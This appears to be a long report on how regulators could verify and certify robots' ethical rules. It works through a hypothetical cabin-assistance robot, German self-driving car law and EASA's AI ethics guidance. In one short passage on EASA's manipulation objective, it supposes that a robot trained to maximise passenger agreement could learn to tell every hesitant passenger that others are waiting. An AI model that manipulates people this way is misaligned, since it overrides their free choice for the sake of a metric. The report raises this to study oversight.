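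The weakness of enclaves is that everyone has to trust the chip. In 2025 university researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack needed physical access, which a robot's owner always has. An owner with a stolen key could forge reports, so the authority would need a way to cancel the keys of compromised chips.

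The other technique, a zero-knowledge proof, does not depend on trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the maker could prove that a governor with a given fingerprint chooses a permitted action in all 16 states. The inspector's computer would check the proof without receiving any of the code.

For something as small as that governor, an ordinary computer could probably produce the proof in seconds or minutes. Large models are much harder. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. A robot that made ten decisions a second and had to prove each one in time would need proofs about 9,000 times faster than that, though newer methods are probably faster than zkLLM. The proof would also cover only the inputs in that run. It would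 not show how the model behaves with other passengers, or whether the microphone had picked up the right words.

The cabin robot's governor seems to need neither technique. It is a few lines long and contains no valuable secret, so the maker could publish it. Enclaves are more useful for testing a supplier's controller, and zero-knowledge proofs would mainly help a maker that did not trust the inspector to keep its code confidential.

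### Rules on a public ledger

Jan Liphardt has proposed publishing robots' rules where nobody can secretly change them. In *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, Liphardt (2025) writes that OpenMind's robots download "immutable guardrails like Asimov's Laws of Robotics" from the Ethereum blockchain when they start. A blockchain is a database that many independent computers copy and check, which makes past entries very hard to alter. Liphardt has a commercial interest in the idea as the founder and chief executive of OpenMind, a San Francisco company that builds such robots and an operating system for them.

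If the cabin robot's rules were published, passengers and critics could read them before boarding, and the maker could not claim after an incident that the rules had always been different. But the robot might not follow them. Somebody would still have to show that the controller obeys the published rules, and attestation would have to show that the robot is running that controller.

A ledger's permanence can also be a drawback, because rules may need correcting. The cabin robot's third rule was faulty in its first draft, and the repaired version still doesn't work for deaf passengers. A ledger can hold a corrected version beside the old one, but somebody must have the authority to decide which one the robots should load. If the public trusts a regulator to do that, the regulator could keep the rules in its own signed register, with copies at universities or consumer groups to expose any secret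 change. A blockchain would be most useful where there is no such regulator.

### Updates and learning

Every update changes a fingerprint, so the register needs an entry for each new version. The authority would delay security repairs for months if it repeated the whole approval each time, but the original inspection would soon be worthless if it accepted every update on the maker's word.

For road vehicles, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, already requires approval of both the vehicle type and the manufacturer's system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, which approved systems may be affected, whether those systems still comply, and whether it sought a new approval. It must also consider whether earlier test results still apply. The authority must be able to consult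 the approval documents for at least ten years after production ends.

An approved vehicle system can have a software identification number, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes as a dedicated identifier defined by the manufacturer. Inspectors can conveniently read software versions through the car's standard diagnostic port. However, altered software could carry the same number, whereas a fingerprint is derived from the software itself. For the cabin robot, the register could list both, so that staff see "version 3.1" and the server checks the fingerprint.

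The table gives four possible updates to the cabin robot and the evidence each would require.

| Update | Governor and its settings | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New greeting | Unchanged | Confirmation that it still begins with "cabin robot" |
| New speech recogniser | Unchanged | Tests with different voices, languages and noise |
| Agreement lasts ten minutes instead of one | Changed | A new decision about the rule, then tests of the timing |
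| New main controller | Unchanged | Physical trials, and a check that the lock still controls the arm |

Changes to the speech recogniser are the easiest to underestimate. After such a change, the governor's fingerprint would still match and all 48 state-action pairs would still be correct, but the robot might start to hear "yes" where it used to hear "no".

Physical trials limit how often a maker can change the robot. Repeating the 300,000 staged encounters would take about six months, so a maker that issued a new controller every month could never finish testing one before releasing the next. It would have to release fewer versions or rely more on the governor, which would not change.

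If a robot learns while in service, it changes without any update. Winfield and Jirotka observe that verification methods usually assume fixed behaviour, so learning is likely to invalidate the result. Attestation would show that the weights had changed, because new weights give a new fingerprint, and the robot would fail its next gate check. To avoid this, the maker could collect experience from the whole fleet, train a new version in the laboratory and submit it as an update.

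Fixed weights are not quite enough, because a robot based on a language model can also keep written notes of past conversations and act on them later. The cabin robot might note that the passenger in 14A liked being held by the arm, then hold the arm of whoever sat there on the next flight. The simplest remedy is to erase such notes after every flight.

### Widening permission in stages

Certification usually requires a product to pass a fixed set of tests. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes instead that a regulator approve pairs of a use and a context, and revise the list as evidence comes in. For the cabin robot, guiding by voice during boarding would be one pair and guiding by touch in turbulence another. The paper cites drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as evidence that a regulator can work this way.

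Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, develop the idea using the example of an urban delivery robot. Designers first write formal models of what the robot should do and test the design in simulation. The models can expose conflicts, such as between arriving on time and driving slowly in crowds. The designers then try the robot in a controlled real-world setting and look for scenarios where it is likely to fail. Finally, the robot works among the public under close monitoring. Its permission to operate expands if results are good, but narrows or ends if performance worsens or a new risk is discovered. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the process "terminates yet starts again", because the robot's surroundings keep changing.

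For the cabin robot, the last part of this process might have three stages.

| Permitted use | Context | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by voice | Boarding, with a crew member beside the robot | 3,000 crew orders to hold still, all obeyed |
| Guidance by voice and touch | Boarding, with a crew member within sight | 300,000 encounters without an unwanted touch |
| Guidance by voice and touch | Boarding and smooth flight | Separate drills before any use in an evacuation |

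Twenty robots that each offered help 200 times a day would complete 300,000 encounters in 75 days. This would be much faster than using ten mock-up cabins, and the encounters would involve real passengers. The authority could enter each new permission in the register, and the governor could keep the arm locked wherever the register did not permit touch.

Unlike patients in a drug trial, airline passengers have not agreed to help measure how often a robot grabs people. The airline could tell them when they book and offer seats on another flight. The authority could also require stronger laboratory evidence before the first stage, so that trials with passengers confirm an existing result.

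Bakirtzis and colleagues warn that "deploy and monitor" leads to repeated failures and harm. They say that regulators still lack much of what dynamic certification needs, including good ways to measure uncertainty and to tell whether a system respects the intended values. Without these, they expect dynamic certification to become a checklist. Commercial pressure could weaken it further, because an airline that has planned its crews around the robots will resist new restrictions on them. Before the first stage begins, the authority should therefore publish the thresholds for restricting the robots.

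### Robots that check their own assumptions

A robot's microphone can fail suddenly, and months can pass before the next official review. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a robot monitor whether it is still within the limits of its certification. They call this self-certification, although the robot does not approve itself and cannot renew an approval that no longer applies.

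The robot would carry a safety model, which lists the assumptions made in its approval, and a self model, which describes how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the robot can detect that something is wrong, then ignore that sensor, change its plans or notify a person. A sensor that reports on time but incorrectly is harder to detect, though the robot may do so if the readings don't have the expected form.

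The cabin robot's safety model might include the assumption that the maker tested the robot's speech recogniser in noise of up to 80 decibels. If the cabin became louder, the robot would stop accepting spoken agreement and keep its arm locked. It could check the aircraft type and the signal from the crew's hold button in the same way. These checks cover only assumptions that somebody wrote down, and they often depend on the sensors they are supposed to check. They also need a safe response to each failure. Holding still is reasonable during boarding, but not in an evacuation with people behind the robot.

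### The ethical black box

An ethical black box is a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. If the cabin robot takes an unwilling passenger's arm, the box's records might show why, which her account and the crew's probably will not. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of an open standard for these recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* and asked for comments.

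The draft specifies one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that summarises the contents, and many that contain operational data. Each operational record can include motor positions, touch and distance readings, sound, a camera image, a command, and a code for the robot's decision along with the reason for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

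The format is a useful start, but several parts of it would have to change before an authority could rely on it for the cabin robot.

- Every field for sensors, motors and decisions is optional. A recorder could comply with the draft and contain nothing about why the robot touched someone. The authority should require the four facts, the proposed action, the governor's response and the fingerprint of the software.
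- The suggested interval for motor and sensor data is two seconds. That is too long to show whether the robot let go within one second of a refusal, so the recorder should also write an entry whenever a fact or an action changes.
- The draft does not set a minimum capacity. At the rates in its sample log, a recorder with room for 400 records would start to overwrite them after about 11 minutes, long before a passenger could complain on landing.
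- The checksum on each record detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. If the security chip signed each record together with the fingerprint of the previous one, an investigator could detect a change or a gap.

There are also smaller errors, as expected in version 0.1. For example, in the sample log, the resume command has the same time as the halt command, although it appears among records written more than ten seconds later. In a real investigation, this would make it impossible to tell how long the robot had obeyed the halt command.

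### The privacy cost

To capture enough evidence to settle every dispute, a recorder would have to run for the whole flight, collecting images and sound of everyone in the cabin, including children and people who are asleep. The draft standard allows for camera images and sound but does not limit who may access them or how long anyone may keep them. Charisi and colleagues had already listed data privacy as an open research question.

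Recording also conflicts with a requirement proposed earlier for the cabin robot, that it keep no image of a passenger for more than an hour after landing. If a passenger complained the next morning, the robot would already have erased the images. If it had kept only its conclusions, such as "agreement: yes, from speech", the investigator could not tell whether she had said "no, thanks".

A narrower recording would resolve most of this conflict. The robot could keep ten seconds of sound around each request for agreement and no images. At 200 requests a day, that is about 33 minutes of sound, instead of the whole ten-hour working day. It could encrypt the clips so that only an investigator could open them, and erase them after 30 days unless somebody complained. The clips would still catch neighbours' conversations, and they would not show a refusal by gesture. Data from the force sensor in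 the robot's hand would help with gestures, because they show whether the passenger pulled away and don't identify anyone.

Passengers would also need some assurance that the robot follows these limits. Pillai and colleagues' system lets people use their phones to find out which drones may have filmed them, without revealing their own location. They can then request the signed record of how a drone handles its video. Passengers in an aircraft cabin already know which robot is filming them, so they would only need to request the record. It shows which programs had permission to use the unblurred video, but not whether the blurring worked well, which an inspector would have to test.

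### Investigating incidents and withdrawing approval

Winfield and Jirotka attribute public trust in airliners partly to strict certification and partly to thorough, visible accident investigations, and they suggest a similar investigating body for driverless cars. But an ethical failure can be harder to notice than an air accident, because it may leave no injury or damage. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as battery charging and wrong autonomous decisions, but not ethical hazards. If makers had to report only injuries, nobody would investigate a robot that gently held a passenger by the arm against their will.

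The authority could require a report whenever the robot touched someone without a recorded agreement or moved after an order to hold still. Software could find these cases in the logs, but not cases where the robot had wrongly recorded a yes. Passengers, including those who do not speak the crew's language, would therefore need an easy way to complain.

Suppose a passenger reports that the robot took her arm after she had refused. The log shows that the software matched the register, the recogniser recorded a yes and the governor permitted the touch. In the sound clip, she says "no, thanks", so the fault was in the recogniser and the governor worked correctly. Until the maker has a tested replacement, the authority could withdraw permission for touch from every robot with that recogniser but still allow guidance by voice.

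The authority would withdraw the permission by changing one entry in the register, and each robot would lose it at its next gate check. Robots with a stored answer could keep the permission for up to 24 hours, and those already in the air would keep it until they landed unless the airline told the crew to stop them. German law on self-driving cars also provides for revocation, under its own procedures. Every robot with the same software has the same fault, so the authority might have to stop all of them on the same day, whereas a mistake by one flight attendant leaves the rest of the crew able to work. An airline that uses robots to help passengers off an aircraft therefore needs enough human crew to do it without them.

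## How Germany approves an ethical rule in self-driving cars

German law already requires a public authority to approve an ethical rule inside a machine. Since July 2021 the Road Traffic Act has allowed cars to operate without a driver on public roads, within approved areas, if they have a system for avoiding accidents. Section 1e(2) no. 2 sets three conditions for this system:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
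- If it cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must consider how important each one is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The federal government's bill gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021).

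### Where the rule came from

The conditions draw on the work of an ethics commission that the transport minister set up in 2016 and that reported in 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Rule 7 of its report puts human life above animals and property when an accident is unavoidable. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features or offsetting victims against one another, for instance by sacrificing one person to save several. The act includes the ban on distinguishing by personal features but not the ban on offsetting.

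The commission also had trouble with offsetting. Its members could not agree on how to reconcile the ban on offsetting with general programming to reduce the number of injuries, which may be justifiable under rule 9. According to rule 8, a real choice between one life and another depends so much on the situation that nobody can program an answer beyond ethical doubt.

Long before self-driving cars, lawyers discussed whether to punish people who made such choices. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon from a full passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. He thought the official was not culpable. The commission warned against turning such judgements into software. When a court excuses one person's choice in an emergency, it does not thereby allow a manufacturer to plan the same choice for thousands of cars.

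The German federal government also considered it unworkable to regulate dilemmas one by one, because any list would have gaps. It preferred an abstract rule that limits what programmers may do and is compatible with the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life. This rule settles only some dilemmas.

| The car can protect only one of these | What the rules require | Where |
|---|---|---|
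| A cyclist or a parked van | Protect the cyclist | Act |
| A person aged 20 or one aged 70 | Ignore their ages | Act |
| Its own passenger or a pedestrian | Do not rank the pedestrian lower | Ordinance under the act |
| One pedestrian or five | No specific rule | |

The requirement about passengers is sometimes called the Mercedes rule, because a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The rule forbids ranking pedestrians below passengers but allows ranking them above, so a car that always sacrificed its passenger would comply.

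Germany intended its rules to fill the gap until the European Union had its own. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022 for the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses very similar wording. It forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, and it forbids ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside.

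### What the manufacturer submits

The approval procedure is in the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), a federal transport ministry ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026. Section 3(8) requires a car to avoid collisions by first detecting other road users, bystanders, animals and objects. The car must then use the act's rule to weigh the risks to everything the law protects, predict how each person or object will move, and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result, usually braking or swerving. Winfield's consequence engine did much the same for the e-pucks, which move far more slowly than cars.

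The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority with these items:

- a declaration that the car meets the requirements, including section 3(8)
- an operating manual and a functional description
- a safety concept, which identifies dangerous situations and the car's response to them
- a cybersecurity concept
- a catalogue of test scenarios
- evidence that the car can handle conditions that tests cannot reproduce.

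The authority examines the documents and the car, or hires a qualified outside body to do so. It can also ask for any further information it needs.

Annex 3 of the ordinance lists what the documents must cover. The functional description, for example, must include block diagrams, the weather the car can handle and its reactions to hand signals. No item covers how the car weighs one harm against another, so unless the authority asked, a manufacturer could complete the list without explaining how its car would choose between two people.

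That makes the manufacturer's declaration more important. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr published its reasons with a draft of the ordinance, *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022). For a transitional period, it was willing to accept the declaration on technical requirements that nobody could yet check, but it did not specify which ones. The weighing of harms is an obvious candidate, and the ministry's one-sentence commentary on section 3(8) does not mention testing.

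The ministry considered it essential for the authority's staff to attend practical tests of the car rather than approve it on paper alone. It estimated that each approval would take up to 900 hours of their time. If they spent all of that time watching two-minute encounters, they would see 27,000 of them. If they saw no failures, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 9,000. For rarer failures, the authority has to rely heavily on the manufacturer's own tests and simulations.

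### What the tests measure

The authority selects test scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue, so the manufacturer knows every possible scenario in advance. The authority must see the car drive in real traffic, where nobody controls what the other road users do, and it adds simulations and manoeuvres on a test track. Testers may introduce faults or take the car outside its intended surroundings. The manufacturer has to justify the coverage of the tests with data, and the tests must be able to show that the car is safer than one with a human driver.

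Simulators can be used only if their results do not differ significantly from those of a representative set of real trials. Every relevant requirement in the ordinance needs at least a simulated test, and the tests of dangerous scenarios need at least three different settings.

The criteria for passing are precise where they concern physics. The car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses at up to 7 kilometres per hour or a cyclist who crosses at up to 25, at any speed in its permitted range. Another criterion covers a vehicle that cuts in ahead. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, *t*, satisfies

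*t* > *v* / 2*a* + *r* + *b* / 2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, *a* is its braking deceleration, *r* is its reaction time and *b* is the time its brakes need to reach full force. For a car with seated, belted passengers, the ordinance assumes that *a* is 6 metres per second squared, *r* is 0.1 seconds and *b* is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

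If the car has less time than that, the ordinance no longer requires it to avoid the collision. The car must brake to lose as much speed as possible, while taking into account how the braking and the impact would affect its passengers. It may swerve only if the general rules on collisions allow it, and it must brake instead if swerving would no longer work. This probably resolves many apparent dilemmas, because a car that brakes hard in its own lane does not have to choose a victim.

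None of the criteria covers the remaining cases. Section 3(8) is one of the ordinance's requirements, so the authority should see at least a simulation of how the car weighs risks. But if the simulated car swerved towards the older of two pedestrians, the inspector would have no criterion for deciding whether it had passed. The ordinance also does not require anyone to publish the scenarios or the results, so it gives outsiders no way to find out how the authority tested a particular car's ethical rule.

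### How an inspector could test the ethical rule

The ban on personal characteristics is easiest to check if programmers wrote the part of the car that compares manoeuvres. Suppose this part gives each manoeuvre *a* a cost and picks the lowest:

cost(*a*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*a*)

Here *pᵢ*(*a*) is the estimated probability that the manoeuvre kills person *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight given to that person's life. An inspector could read the code and confirm that the weights do not depend on age, sex or constitution, and are no lower for people outside the car than for those inside.

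Equal weights are not enough, because personal characteristics can also affect the probabilities of harm. A frail 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. If the car estimates this risk from people's appearance, it will tend to steer towards the younger person. The government lists physical constitution as an example of a personal characteristic, so the estimate arguably breaks the rule, although the car's designers might defend it as more accurate.

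The inspector also cannot insist that the car ignore age altogether. Section 3(8) requires the car to predict how people will move, and a small child beside the road is more likely to run out than an adult. The car may therefore use age to predict a person's movements but not to value the person's life. In a learned controller, the same numerical weights might do both, and nobody could separate the two uses by reading the weights.

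The inspector could instead run pairs of simulated accidents that differ only in one person's apparent age. Both would start when a collision was already unavoidable, and the person would move the same way in each. If the car's choice changed with the person's age over many pairs, the manufacturer would have to explain why. The test for software doping uses the same approach. The ordinance does not mention paired tests, but the authority could ask the manufacturer to include them in its catalogue.

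### Control after approval

Section 4(5) requires the authority to approve any change to an approved vehicle before anyone uses it. Read literally, this covers every software update. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport expected approving a change to take about half as much work as a new approval, and proposed fees of up to €44,620 for a change and up to €89,240 for a new approval. A company that updated its cars every month would find this slow and expensive.

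The authority can check at any time whether the conditions for approval still hold. Under section 5(5), manufacturers must also give it access to software and algorithms on request, as part of market surveillance. The list of application documents does not include source code, so an inspector who wants to read it before approval would have to request it as further information.

Section 6 obliges the authority to revoke an approval in several situations, including unauthorised changes that take the car outside its approval, false or incomplete declarations, falsified test results, and vehicles that no longer meet the act's requirements. The authority must also revoke an approval if a danger to life or limb cannot be ruled out. Read literally, this condition applies to every car, so the authority presumably reads it more narrowly. It can suspend an approval while it investigates, and an appeal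 does not delay the revocation.

These powers would be difficult to use against a car that had broken the ethical rule, because its recorder stores too little about the car's decisions. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires 13 kinds of data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, such as position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and commands from outside. The list is exhaustive, and it does not include the people the car detected or the manoeuvres it compared. Investigators could see that a car swerved and how sharply, but they could not tell from the required data whether it had detected a second pedestrian, which an ethical black box would record.

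After the vehicle is approved, its owner must also define an operating area. A state authority usually approves this area separately, after checking that this type of car can cope with the roads there. The authority may at first forbid the car to carry passengers or goods in the area. This process resembles dynamic certification, except that two different authorities make the decisions.

### One life or five

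Some legal scholars object that the act does not settle whether a car should kill one person to save five. They argue that the state, not manufacturers, must decide this. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions against known risks to life. If manufacturers could program cars to save more people, a state that declined to consider doing so would also be allowing people to die.

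Germans who object to offsetting one life against another usually cite the constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using the innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Most German legal scholars conclude that the state may not offset lives at all. The ethics commission cited the same judgement.

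But the passengers on a hijacked aircraft are identifiable people whom the state would kill deliberately. A programmer does not know who will be on the road, and the car can only estimate how likely each manoeuvre is to hurt somebody. The commission recognised this difference and argued that a program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in the interest even of those it later harms.

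In a simple example of this argument, six people know that one of them will stand alone in front of a car and the other five will stand together, but not who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car hits the group and a one in six chance if it hits the person standing alone, so all six have a reason to prefer a car programmed to hit the lone person. The argument fails if some people are more likely than others to be the one alone. If pedestrians usually walk alone while other people travel in full minibuses, the pedestrians would bear more of the risk so that the passengers bear less. The commission also held that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

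Participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to save the larger number of people. But they also preferred to save the young, which German law forbids cars to do. A legislature that used public preferences to justify saving more people would have to explain why it ignored the preference for the young.

The cars will have some policy on how to weigh the number of people at risk, whether or not the law prescribes one. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, where five people each face a 10% risk of death, or swerve towards one person who faces a 20% risk. The cost formula adds the risks, giving 0.5 for staying and 0.2 for swerving, so the car swerves. Another manufacturer might program its car to minimise the highest risk that any one person faces. That car stays in its lane, because 10% is less than 20%. Neither program uses personal characteristics, and both manufacturers could say they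 aim to reduce harm.

The government answers that nobody can list every dilemma. That is a good reason not to write a rule for each one, but it does much less to justify letting manufacturers keep their method of adding up risks secret. The authority could require them to disclose the method in the functional description, and parliament could decide later whether to prescribe one.

### What a cabin robot could borrow

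Much of the procedure would suit the cabin robot. A regulator could require approval before each change and access to the governor's code, revoke approval for false declarations, and approve the robot together with the type of aircraft it works in. But the regulator would need to ask for more than three test settings, because testing three of the robot's 16 states, picked at random, would have a 65% chance of missing both errors in the controller that ignored the crew.

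Germany's rules on human orders are also useful. Each car has a human technical supervisor who can deactivate it remotely at any time. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. The cabin robot's rules cover only the crew's order to hold still. Its maker could add that the robot must refuse an order to take a passenger's arm unless she has agreed, but must always obey an order to hold still.

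The ban on considering personal characteristics is poorly suited to cabin robots, which should take some of them into account. A deaf passenger needs a visual signal, and a blind one may need a guiding hand. The ban could apply only to decisions about whom to help first, but even there a frail passenger may have a good claim to priority.

Giving human life the highest priority would also change the repaired rule 3, which allows only voice guidance for a reluctant passenger in the aisle. If her refusal endangered the people behind her, the German ranking would favour taking her arm. The cabin safety officer who objected to the repair could cite that ranking. The maker could reply that the ranking applies only when harm is unavoidable, and that the robot cannot determine this until voice guidance has failed.

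A self-driving car in difficulty can also put on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place available, whereas a robot that stops in the aisle during an evacuation may be the main danger. The German tests could draw on existing traffic law, international braking standards and the safety record of human drivers. There are no comparable rules for taking a stranger's arm, and airlines are unlikely to have counted how often flight attendants touch passengers who don't want to be touched. A regulator would have to write those rules and collect that data before it could hold a cabin robot to either.

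## Who could approve a robot for an aircraft cabin, and under which law

Germany could assign self-driving cars to its vehicle authority because the law already treated them as motor vehicles. A cabin robot has no settled legal status. Depending on who owns it and what it does, it could be baggage, an assistive device, equipment installed in the aircraft or a tool for the crew, and different authorities deal with each.

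| Legal category | Authority in the US | Authority in the EU | What it examines today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | FAA | National aviation authorities | Battery, size, stowage |
| Assistive device | Department of Transportation | National bodies for disabled passengers' rights | Whether the airline must carry it |
| Installed equipment | FAA | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Fire, crash loads, radio interference, effects of a failure |
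| Crew's tool | FAA, when it oversees the airline | Usually the national aviation authority | The airline's procedures and training |

None of these examinations covers what the robot does when a passenger refuses its help.

### Baggage, aid, equipment or tool

A robot that travels as baggage has to meet the battery limits, which are the same in Europe and the US, and stay stowed or strapped to a seat. View from the Wing argues that such a robot should sit by a window outside the exit rows and not walk around during the flight. These restrictions would suit an event company's humanoid, but they would prevent a robot meant to help people in the cabin from doing its job.

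If a passenger with a disability brings the robot to help her, it may count as an assistive device. US rules generally require an airline to carry such a device if the airline can do so safely. The EU's Regulation 1107/2006 entitles disabled passengers to bring up to two pieces of mobility equipment free of charge, subject to space and the rules on dangerous goods. The category can also change the battery limit: US rules allow some mobility aids a removable battery of up to 300 watt-hours, although the Unitree G1's 421 watt-hour battery would still exceed that. Neither law includes a procedure for approving the robot's behaviour.

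The FAA has solved a similar problem for portable oxygen concentrators, which passengers with lung disease use during flights. It used to approve each model by name, but since 2016 it has published criteria, such as not interfering with the aircraft's radios, and the maker states on the label that the device meets them. Airline staff only have to read the label. The FAA could do the same for guide robots, with criteria such as opening the hand within one second when a passenger pulls away. The label would be weaker evidence than an inspection because the maker would be vouching for its own product, but the FAA could introduce it much faster.

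If the airline owns the robot and bolts a charging dock to the cabin floor, the dock becomes part of the aircraft, and the FAA or EASA must approve the design change. If the agency treated the robot as equipment too, its engineers would classify each possible failure by severity. On the scale both agencies use for large aircraft, a failure that causes passengers some physical discomfort is "minor" and may happen more than once in 100,000 flight hours.

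On this scale, a light but unwanted hold on the arm would probably count as minor at most. If 500 robots, each working ten hours a day, together took hold of one unwilling passenger a day, the rate would be one failure per 5,000 hours of operation, which would be acceptable on the scale. A regulator who found this rate unacceptable would need a requirement that did not depend on physical severity.

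A cabin robot would most naturally be treated as crew equipment. Airlines already give their crews tablets and other portable equipment, write procedures for using them and train staff to follow those procedures. The authority that oversees the airline checks this work. The robot would not be a crew member, and it could not replace any of the flight attendants that US and EU rules require, roughly one for every 50 seats. Passengers would have no legal duty to obey it as they must obey the crew.

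### EASA's ethics-based assessment

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA goes beyond the existing categories by asking applicants for approval to assess the ethics of any system that uses a trained model. The paper is non-binding guidance and adapts a checklist by a European Commission expert group. It contains eight ethics objectives. The first is to carry out the assessment, and the other seven specify most of its content.

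| Objective | Evidence that EASA expects | Where it would matter in the cabin robot |
|---|---|---|
| No overreliance, attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation | Tests that end users can oversee the system | The crew's hold button |
| Compliance with data protection law | A record or a data protection impact assessment | Sound clips of passengers |
| No unfair bias that could harm performance or safety | A policy or other means of making developers aware of bias | Recognition of different accents |
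| End users know that they are dealing with AI and what it records | A manual, or a message from the system | The words "cabin robot" |
| Analysis of harm to the environment and human health | Answers about energy, noise, emissions and effects on people | Unwanted touch |
| New skills for those who use the system | Training, then mentoring on the job | Learning when to stop the robot |
| No loss of existing skills | Practice and tests of proficiency | Guiding passengers without the robot |

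Much of this evidence concerns the developer's process. An applicant can meet the expectation on bias by making its developers aware of the problem, but they could still build a robot that misunderstands passengers with a strong accent. The separate requirements on training data and performance could reveal the fault if the applicant included such passengers in the data.

The question closest to the cabin robot's rule 1 is in the environmental analysis, where the applicant has to consider whether the system could directly affect people's health, including their right to "physical, mental and moral integrity". A robot plainly could do so by holding a passenger against her will. EASA does not suggest a test for this or say how much of an effect would be too much.

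No test could confirm that a system meets the objective on attachment and manipulation, which requires that it bear "no risk" of either. Even if 300 passengers used the robot and none became attached to it, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 1 in 100. EASA's practical solution is to test whether end users can oversee the system. That works for a pilot with an AI assistant, since a pilot who can still question its advice is not relying on it too much. A passenger can't supervise a robot in the same way, so the equivalent test might be whether she can refuse its help and have it accept the refusal.

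Manipulation also needs a definition. The cabin robot might persuade more passengers to accept a guiding hand by telling them that everyone behind them is waiting. That may be useful to know if it is true, but a robot trained to get as many agreements as possible could learn to say it to every hesitant passenger.

In its concept paper, EASA leaves questions about work and society at large to other European or national authorities, and treats most of its privacy questions as a matter of compliance with data protection law. A company seeking approval for a cabin robot might therefore have to deal with an aviation authority, a data protection authority and perhaps a body for disabled passengers' rights.

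### From guidance to a proposed rule

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for aviation rules on AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the act changes aviation law so that future rules take account of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says the proposal should also prepare for AI in areas of aviation that the article does not cover.

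The proposed duties depend on how much the system does without a person. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as helping people obtain information or make decisions. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

Three ethics objectives appear in the summary of the rulemaking by Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia:

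- The applicant must avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, in both the data and the trained models.
- A Level 2 system must carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the end user.
- A Level 2 system and its concept of operations, which describes how people will use it, must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics".

In this summary, the first objective no longer applies only to bias that could affect safety. This change would help a passenger whom the robot repeatedly ignores because of her accent, even if she is never in danger. Another presentation shows that overreliance has moved to the human factors requirements (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

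The third objective could cover almost every worry about the cabin robot, because most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to seize someone who had said no. This objective is also the hardest to verify. The applicant could ask passengers and crew which characteristics they find unacceptable and turn their answers into statements that can be checked, as in the cabin robot's hazard table. The inspector would also have to check whether the people consulted resembled those on board.

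### Asking aviation professionals

EASA ran a three-week survey, which closed in January 2024, to find out what people consider acceptable. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports how 231 aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 7, in eight hypothetical cases. These included an AI system that monitored a pilot's body for signs of excessive workload and one that allocated airlines to terminals.

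The average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Trust scored lowest of the three, at 4.28. Of the eight cases, respondents most liked the allocation of terminals, at 4.88, and least liked an air traffic control system that might erode controllers' skills. The report's summary states that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but its detailed results give 171 of 231, or 74%.

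In the six cases where the survey asked about regulation, between 80% and 98% of respondents were in favour, and most chose EASA as the main authority. When asked who should be accountable when people and AI work together, 39% named the organisation that deploys the system and only 6% named the person using it. For the cabin robot, this would suggest holding the airline accountable rather than a nearby flight attendant.

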